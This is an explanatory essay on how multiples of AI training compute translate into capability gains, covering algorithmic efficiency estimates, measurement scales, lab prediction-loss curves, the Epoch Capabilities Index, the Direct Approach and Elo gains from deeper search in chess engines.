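# Translating compute multiples into human-meaningful capability gaps

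## Compute multiples, effective compute and kinds of measuring scale

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often state it as a multiple of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. They might say that a leading lab will gain 1,000 times more "effective compute" over the next few years. Readers from outside the field will want to know how much better than a human expert that would make the AI, but the multiple only compares machines with other machines. Comparing the AI with people requires a conversion rate, which is the number of points gained on some scale of ability for each tenfold increase in compute.

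Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets out when the company must add safeguards, also set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of average progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew roughly 35 times a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was 35², or about 1,000 times more in one year. In 2026 Anthropic restated it as a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, which still requires choosing a unit for capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt's median forecast in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is about a million times more effective compute in the first year after AI takes over all of a lab's research and development.

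### What effective compute counts

Training compute is what the developer uses once, to make the model. Inference compute is what anyone uses each time they run the finished model, and it grows with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of copies running. The two interact. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent's measured capability changed when the institute raised the cap on the compute the agent could use per task. A multiple of training compute alone therefore leaves out part of what determines measured capability.

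Training compute used to be fairly easy to measure. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, once made up 90 to 99% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data, and distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Official counts often leave this compute out.

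An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A thousandfold increase is three OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. OOMs are handy because successive increases can be combined by adding their OOMs instead of multiplying the multiples.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. This is the compute that older methods would have needed to match the model's performance. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations, and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better algorithms. To find the efficiency gain, the company uses the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms, which relates their training compute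 to performance, to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ operations, the efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Effective compute has then grown tenfold, although training compute has only tripled.

Nobody in this example ever ran the 2025 algorithms at 10²⁶ operations. That part comes from extending a curve.

The number of operations depends on money and hardware, so a year's growth in effective compute has three factors. The first two numbers below are round numbers for illustration. Their product is close to the growth of 4.1 times a year that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites for notable models.

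| Factor | Multiple in one year | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the training run | 3 | 0.48 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6 | 0.78 |
| Effective compute | about 25 | 1.40 |

At that pace, a lab achieves the 1,000-fold gain in a little over two years. The mix varies a lot, though. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

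### How fast algorithms improve

For the sixfold figure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first gave each of 179 models a single capability score, which they fitted from results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is what a given training recipe gains from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes and one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. To turn that into compute one has to undo the logarithm: e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, so each year the same score takes roughly six times less compute.

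The estimate is most vulnerable to errors in k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Taken separately, the three families, with four models each, give estimates of 4×, 5× and 20× a year. With confidence intervals, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Other methods don't narrow this much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5 times a year from the length of tasks that AI agents complete, with an interval from roughly 2 to 37. After reviewing the literature, Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10 times a year when post-training is included, and gives 80% odds to the range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year, but for how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Distillation contributes a great deal to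 that fall. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but somebody had to train BERT first. Gains of this sort reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities but don't make new ones possible.

A deeper problem, which more data would not fix, is that a change in model design may have no single compute multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the LSTM (standard for language before 2017) and the Transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loose target for prediction error, and 29 times to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a multiplier of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer. That estimate extends about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments and could be well off,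 but it is plausible that the multiplier grows with compute.

The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each word, the efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, with no growth. Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply either. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would multiply to a gain of 21.7 times, but together they delivered 7.9 times. The multiplication in the table above assumes that the baseline doesn't matter and that gains do multiply.

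Davidson thinks the problem is small in practice if a company compares each new model with its algorithms from a few months or a year earlier, at nearly the same scale. In his hypothetical example, holding compute at its 2025 level lowers the efficiency gain from a little over 3 to 2.5. His view seems fair for one year, but when a forecast multiplies many such yearly gains into a factor of 1,000 or a million, the baseline is far behind the final model, and the forecaster should specify which baseline it is.

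### Ten times the chips or ten times the efficiency

Two labs can each gain one OOM of effective compute and end up with models that need different amounts of computation per word. Under the usual scaling recipe, a model's size grows with about the square root of its training compute, and the computation it needs per word grows in proportion to its size. If one lab uses ten times as many training operations with its old algorithms, its model will be √10, or about 3.2, times larger and need about 3.2 times as much computation per word. If another lab keeps its training compute fixed and finds algorithms that are ten times as efficient, the computation per word stays the same as long as the model's size does.

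The two models perform equally well, but on the same chips, the lab with the better algorithms can run about three copies for every one its rival can run. If the rival bought ten times as many chips for its training run, it can use them to run copies afterwards, which makes up the difference in total output. A rival that trained for longer instead of buying more chips can't make up the difference this way.

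*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because developers made them larger and let them reason for longer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that cheaper copies of an AI can't substitute for more capable ones, at least in AI research. If they could, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. If AI gets cheaper but not more capable, people still have to do the tasks it can't, and those tasks hold up the rest.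 If it gets more capable but not cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more tasks. This argument comes from a model and depends heavily on the assumption that tasks complement one another. Still, anyone converting a compute multiple into "better than an expert" has to say how much of it went into skill. Greenblatt's conversion splits each OOM among skill, speed and number of copies.

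### Logarithmic returns and power laws

Returns are logarithmic when each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to a score:

S = a + b × log₁₀(C).

With b = 10, a model that scores 50 at 10²⁴ operations scores 60 at 10²⁵ and 70 at 10²⁶. A thousandfold increase in compute adds 30 points, whatever the starting amount.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies a quantity by about the same factor:

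T = A × C^γ.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.454 when T is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Since 10^0.454 is about 2.8, an agent with a T of one hour would reach about 2.8 hours with 10 times the effective compute, 8 hours with 100 times and 23 hours with 1,000 times.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

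log T = log A + γ × log C,

which has the same form as the equation for S. A power law in task length is a straight line in the logarithm of task length. So the two laws need not compete at all, and the same models can obey both.

With Ho and colleagues' average k, for example, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, to a model's score. They also fitted a formula that converts scores into task lengths in minutes, T = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58), and by that formula the extra 0.39 multiplies task length by about 4.2. The difference between this figure and the 2.8 above suggests how rough these rates are. Plotted against OOMs of compute, the score is a straight line, which someone could use to argue that AI progress is steady. Task length plotted on the same axis curves upward ever more steeply, so someone could argue that progress is accelerating. If task length is instead plotted against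 the raw number of operations, the curve flattens, because ten times the operations gives only about four times the length, and someone could argue that progress is running into diminishing returns.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Which picture to believe depends on what comparisons the numbers on the axis support. The usual terms for this come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 classified measuring scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information that the scale records.

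An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race. Squaring the numbers, taking their logarithms or applying any other increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Time and counts of operations are both measured on ratio scales.

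The capability score of Ho and colleagues has the form of an interval scale. Their model fits equally well if one adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by the same factor, and adjusts the rest of the model to match. They set zero, somewhat arbitrarily, at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The steps of 0.49 and 0.56 look comparable, but it would be a mistake to call GPT-5 66% more capable than GPT-4, because that percentage depends on where zero is set.

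The formula for task length converts the same scores to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The ranking is unchanged, but the gaps, which were nearly equal, are now 19 minutes and 158 minutes.

The score's equal steps come from a choice of formula, so they don't show that it is the proper interval scale or that its gaps are the real ones. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. If we write θ for e^C and d for e^D, the same curve becomes θ^α / (θ^α + d^α), where α is the benchmark's slope. Both versions predict exactly the same results on every benchmark, so the results give no reason to prefer either. Measured in θ, however, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about twice the step before it.

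A link to something outside the scale that people already care about, such as hours of work, games won or money, can favour one scale over another. The test for any unit used to translate a compute multiple is therefore whether equal steps mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, and whether the unit still has a meaning above the best human.

Exam percentages have uneven steps and an upper limit. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, and no score can exceed 100%. Rank among people has a clear meaning up to first place, but extending it further requires hypothetical people to outrank. Effective compute is defined without reference to people, so it extends above the level of the best human but doesn't measure how far above that level a system is.

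## Prediction loss and benchmark indices as measures of progress

Prediction loss is the measure of ability that developers can forecast best from compute. To calculate it, they take text that a model did not see in training and find the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026) describes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

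Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that came next. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

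A program that predicts text well can also compress it well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent and describes pretraining as training a compressor. At a loss of 0.77 nats per token, text takes up about 1.1 bits per token. Loss therefore has a true zero and a fixed unit, like length or weight, but it measures prediction error. A model with half the loss of another needs half the storage for the same text, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at anything else.

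### How loss falls with compute

No model can get its loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which name a novelist will give a character. The usual scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run, has a fixed term for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large N and D became. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to a few hundred models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the developer splits the compute between size and data in the best way, the formula gives these values:

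| Training operations | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.077 | 1.767 |

Reducible loss follows a power law in compute, falling by about 30% with each tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase removes about two thirds of the reducible loss, which is 8% of the total loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Loss is easier to predict than a test score partly because pretraining directly reduces it. Loss is also an average over a huge number of tokens, and every small shift in their probabilities changes it.

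Most test scores don't give partial credit in this way. If a task has 20 steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A smooth improvement in per-step accuracy looks like a sudden jump in the score. The result of a multiple-choice test also depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, not only to the right one.

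### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not trained further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) counts 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Private code suits this purpose because the models can't have seen it. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, called the codebase their best held-out test and joked that a model is its loss on that code.

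The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI has not released. The typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

The loss scale doesn't show how significant an improvement of eleven percentage points in four years is. That depends on what the models could do as their loss fell. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the improvements accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could follow as early as 2027. However, people matched most of these abilities to levels of loss only after the models had shown them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,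 quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Kaplan answered two weeks later with Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the chart's values. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all have 0.279. Claude Fable 5.2 has 0.237, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.225.

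OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as the test text, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Comparing the slopes gives different results depending on whether the falls in loss are absolute or relative. From the first model to the last, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.26 and Anthropic's by 0.09, which makes OpenAI's improvement look about three times as large. As percentages of the starting loss, the falls are 26% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic.

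Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and the loss per token is 0.90, the total loss is 900. A newer model might divide the same passage into 900 longer tokens. If it predicts the passage equally well, its total loss is still 900, but its loss per token is 1.0. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the apparent standstill between those models could be an artefact of the tokenizer change.

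### Why the curves give no gain per tenfold compute

Both labs plotted loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which is what a conversion rate between compute and loss requires. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff described a convention in which each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. Half a number would then be a tenfold increase, and loss fell from 0.91 to 0.876 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. That suggests a drop of 0.034 per order of magnitude of compute, but the estimate comes from one pair of models, and the tokenizer may have changed between them.

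Raw compute would not explain much of Anthropic's curve. Most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, reportedly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as adding that many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, so a law that relied only on this number could miss some of the most capable models.

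Effective compute can also be estimated from the loss, but the estimate depends on how much of the loss is irreducible (E), which OpenAI has not published. Loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose reducible loss on that code shrinks by 30% per OOM of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for ordinary text. If E is 0.5, reducible loss fell from 0.404 to 0.261, equivalent to 1.2 OOMs, or 17 times the compute. If E is 0.7, it fell from 0.204 to 0.061, equivalent to 3.4 OOMs, or about 2,600 times the compute.

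Converting between loss and effective compute can also be circular. If a lab uses a scaling curve to convert a lower loss into effective compute, and a forecaster uses the same curve to convert that effective compute back into loss, the forecaster learns nothing about the model's abilities.

### The Direct Approach: from loss to a human comparison

Human prediction loss is a poor anchor for comparing models with people, because predicting the next token is an odd skill that people rarely practise. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) measured it and found that people did worse than even fairly small language models. By this standard, AI overtook people years before it could do most of their jobs.

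The main attempt to get around this is *The Direct Approach*, by Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI. They asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell whether a person or a model had written it. They argued that if the judge can't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can do the work of writing such papers.

The derivation starts by subtracting the irreducible loss from the model's loss. What remains is the average amount of evidence per token that separates human text from the model's imitation of it. An ideal judge, who knows both probability distributions, starts with even odds and updates after every token. When a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author rises on average by the reducible loss each time. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the total has to reach ln 100, or 4.6, so the judge needs about

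4.6 ÷ reducible loss

tokens. With the values in the table above, that is 21 tokens for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 42 tokens for one trained with 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the length by about 1.4.

Real people need more text than the ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a human's, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the length the ideal judge needs by a slowdown factor. The last step is to choose the length of a valuable task and use the scaling law to find the compute required. Suppose the task is a 10,000-token paper and people need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. The model's writing then has to be good enough that the ideal judge needs 200 tokens to identify it, which requires a reducible loss of 0.023 and about 10³⁰ operations with 2022 methods.

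The requirement depends most on the guessed slowdown of 50. If people need only 5 times as much text as the ideal judge, the requirement rises by 6.5 OOMs, to roughly 10³⁷ operations. It also depends on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-examined the data of Hoffmann and colleagues and got an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants and the original slowdown of 50, the requirement falls by about two OOMs.

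The approach also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the range of the experiments and that it applies to scientific papers as it does to web text. Barnett and Besiroglu offered the result as an upper limit on the compute needed, because a model might learn to do the work without imitating people so closely.

The upper limit may be valid, but it is too loose to help much with a forecast. Even at 10²⁸ operations, by the formula, the ideal judge would spot the model within 86 tokens, about a short paragraph. Yet by Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-5 could already handle software tasks that take a person about three hours. Being hard to tell from a person is evidently a far stricter standard than being able to do the person's work. Developers have also moved beyond pure imitation and now train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.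 This can make its writing easier to tell from a person's while making it more useful. Epoch AI's later work on tracking progress relies on benchmarks instead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the capability score of Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the index, models take the place of the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. The share of a benchmark that a model gets right follows the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed:

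P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which controls how sharply results improve as capability rises. When C equals D, the model gets half the answers right. Rearranged, the formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α(C − D),

so a given gain in capability always multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by the same factor.

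This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 73%. With a slope of 1, B is one unit above A, because the natural log of 73/27 is about 1. On a hard benchmark, B gets 50% and model C gets 73%, so C is one unit above B and two above A. The formula then predicts that C would get 88% on the easy benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that it can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. Old and new models can therefore share a scale even though the tests that separated the old ones are now too easy.

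Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-4.5 has a raw score of 2.09 and about 137 points on Anthropic's version of the index, and GPT-5 has a raw score of 2.65. One raw unit is therefore worth roughly 23 points, and ten points are worth about 0.43 units. What ten points mean in odds depends on the benchmark. Suppose the weaker of two models gets half the answers right:

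| Slope of the benchmark | Ten points multiply the odds by | The stronger model gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 90% |

The same ten index points are hard to see near the top of a benchmark, where, at a slope of 3, they would raise a model's score from 98% to 99.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, differ by about ten points on Anthropic's version of the index.

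Index points can also be converted into compute. The Llama models that Ho and colleagues used gained an average of 0.39 raw units from ten times the training compute, or about 9 points per OOM, with rates for the three individual families ranging from 5 to 11. At the average rate, the 6.9 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model correspond to nearly six times the effective compute. However, the Llama models were far weaker than either, and the rate may be different for much stronger models. Errors in the scores are a smaller problem, but not a trivial one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about three quarters of an OOM wide.

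Epoch AI anchored this scale by assigning scores of 130 and 150 to two models, so its scores aren't comparable to IQ scores, although they look similar. One could place people on the scale by giving them the benchmarks, but their scores would depend on which benchmarks they took. People get about 94% on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about what a pronoun refers to. The raw scale has its zero at WinoGrande's difficulty, so with a slope of 1 these people would have a raw score of 2.75, slightly above GPT-5's. A benchmark of graduate-level physics would place the same people far below GPT-5. Item response theory with a single ability score works for models because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but people's strengths differ too much from models' for a single score to compare them.

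### Where loss and the index disagree

The developer measures pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, while the index scores the finished model. Kaplan gives this as a main reason not to rely on loss alone, and his article sets the losses that OpenAI published beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
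| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Lorica points to GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The two measures imply very different increases in compute. On the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss of 0.002 corresponds to between 3% and 7% more compute, while a gain of 22 points, at 9 points per OOM, corresponds to nearly 300 times as much.

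Prediction loss and benchmark indices can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the benchmark index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Some of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 may come from inference compute rather than better training, because o3 uses more of it on each question by reasoning at length before it answers. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many benchmarks test those subjects, so an index built from them could overstate how much a model has improved at other work. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public gets them, which weakens comparisons between the two labs but not the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, since both are OpenAI models.

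Loss can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan's examples are more practical. A developer can alter the loss without harming the finished model by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or by letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. This matters most if regulators or labs ever base a limit on loss, as Pachocki proposes.

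Loss is still informative. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for differences in tokenizers. He then predicted each finished model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of their progress came without improvement in loss.

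Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on web text, code or other material, which somewhat eases the concern about OpenAI's use of code. He cautions that the one-half figure may not hold for the leading closed models. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including longer reasoning.

The balance between the two sources of progress has shifted at the leading labs as well. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster trend to reasoning models and finds it in two other measures too. OpenAI's loss barely moved during those years. Mowshowitz notes how little it differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In 2026 the pattern reversed. Cotra and colleagues estimate that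 OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.022 a year and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast, although there is some dispute about how real the break is. ECI growth has not sped up nearly as much.

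## Elo ratings: what more compute bought in chess and Go

Chess and Go allow a more direct comparison than prediction loss or a benchmark index, because people and machines play the same game. Programmers have also recorded for decades the strength of their programs and the computation used for each move. They measure strength with the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo originally proposed for human chess players.

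### From rating differences to expected scores

If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win scores one point and a draw half a point. Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's expected score. Each further 400 Elo points multiplies that ratio by ten.

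| Rating advantage | Expected score | Ratio of points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Stockfish 15, a version of the leading chess program, has a rating of roughly 3,620 in computer tournaments. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is near 2,850. Under the Elo formula, this 770-point gap implies a ratio of expected scores of 10^(770/400), or about 84 to one. In 85 games against Stockfish, Carlsen would score about one point on average, equivalent to two draws and 83 losses. This assumes that the two ratings are on the same scale, which is doubtful for reasons discussed below.

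It would be wrong to conclude that Stockfish is 84 times as good at chess. As with the capability scores of Ho and colleagues, one can exponentiate the ratings without changing any prediction, a point that Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, makes about chess. If strength is γ = 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

E = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

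Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, which is linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in γ. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it to classify people, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced at 200 points.

Elo gaps can be added, which is a better reason to use Elo than convention. If a player gains 50 points from puzzles and another 50 from studying openings, the total gain is 100. In γ, each of those gains is a factor of 1.33, and the factors have to be multiplied. Drawing gaps side by side on a chart adds them, so the chart should be in Elo.

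Comparisons with people depend heavily on whether we measure gaps in rating points or as ratios of points scored in games. Suppose the median player has a rating of 1,000. Carlsen is then 1,850 rating points above the median and 770 below Stockfish, so the first gap is about 2.4 times the second. As ratios of expected game points, the gaps are 42,000 to one and 84 to one, so the first is 500 times the second.

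### What deeper search buys in chess

More compute per move lets a chess program look ahead to more of the positions that could arise from the current one, so most of the chess evidence concerns inference compute. *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) put the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, without describing the matches behind the figure. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so this would be 100 to 200 points per OOM.

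Hippke, who writes on the forum LessWrong, described a test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time. That copy then played one with half its time, and so on through twelve halvings. Each step had 100 games at first and 1,000 in the lower half of the range. Hippke anchored the series by giving the version that examined 17.5 million positions per move a rating of 3,302, taken from a public list.

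Hippke later added the results of a similar experiment from 2013 with another program, Houdini 3. Converted to Elo points per tenfold increase in search, the two sets of results are:

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8 | Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 to 65,000 | 750 | 750 |
| 65,000 to 1 million | 330 | 450 |
| 1 million to 4 million | 105 | 290 |
| 4 million to 17 million | 56 | no data |

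For Houdini, the gain from one doubling fell from 303 Elo points at the bottom of the range to 136 in the middle and 79 at the top. For Stockfish, it fell unevenly from 335 to 14. Grace's range fits Stockfish 8 at around a million positions per move but doesn't fit Houdini anywhere in the test.

Measured by γ, ten times the search made Stockfish 75 times as strong at the bottom of the range but only 1.4 times as strong at the top. A forecaster who applied one conversion rate across three orders of magnitude could be wrong by well over a thousand Elo points.

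Programs that rely on a neural network show the same flattening. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one from random play in 2.5 days on eight graphics cards. Without any search, it had a rating of 1,658. These are its ratings with search:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from ten times the search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
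| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun rated each version from 100 games against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move. Each version played 50 openings, once with each colour. The margins of error are about 50 points either way, so the last two gains might be equal. The versions with the two largest budgets also examined several lines in parallel, which can lower the quality of a search and may explain some of the flattening.

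### Better chess algorithms, measured in compute

Chess also offers a rare chance to measure effective compute by experiment, because old programs still run. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 played evenly with Stockfish 13, which is about eight years newer, when Stockfish 3 examined 10 million positions per move and Stockfish 13 examined 375,000. The older program therefore needed 27 times the search, which Hippke rounds to 30. But they played only ten games, and an even score over ten games is compatible with a true gap of 100 Elo points or more.

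Stockfish's developers sometimes describe progress in the same terms. They report that a user who upgrades from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

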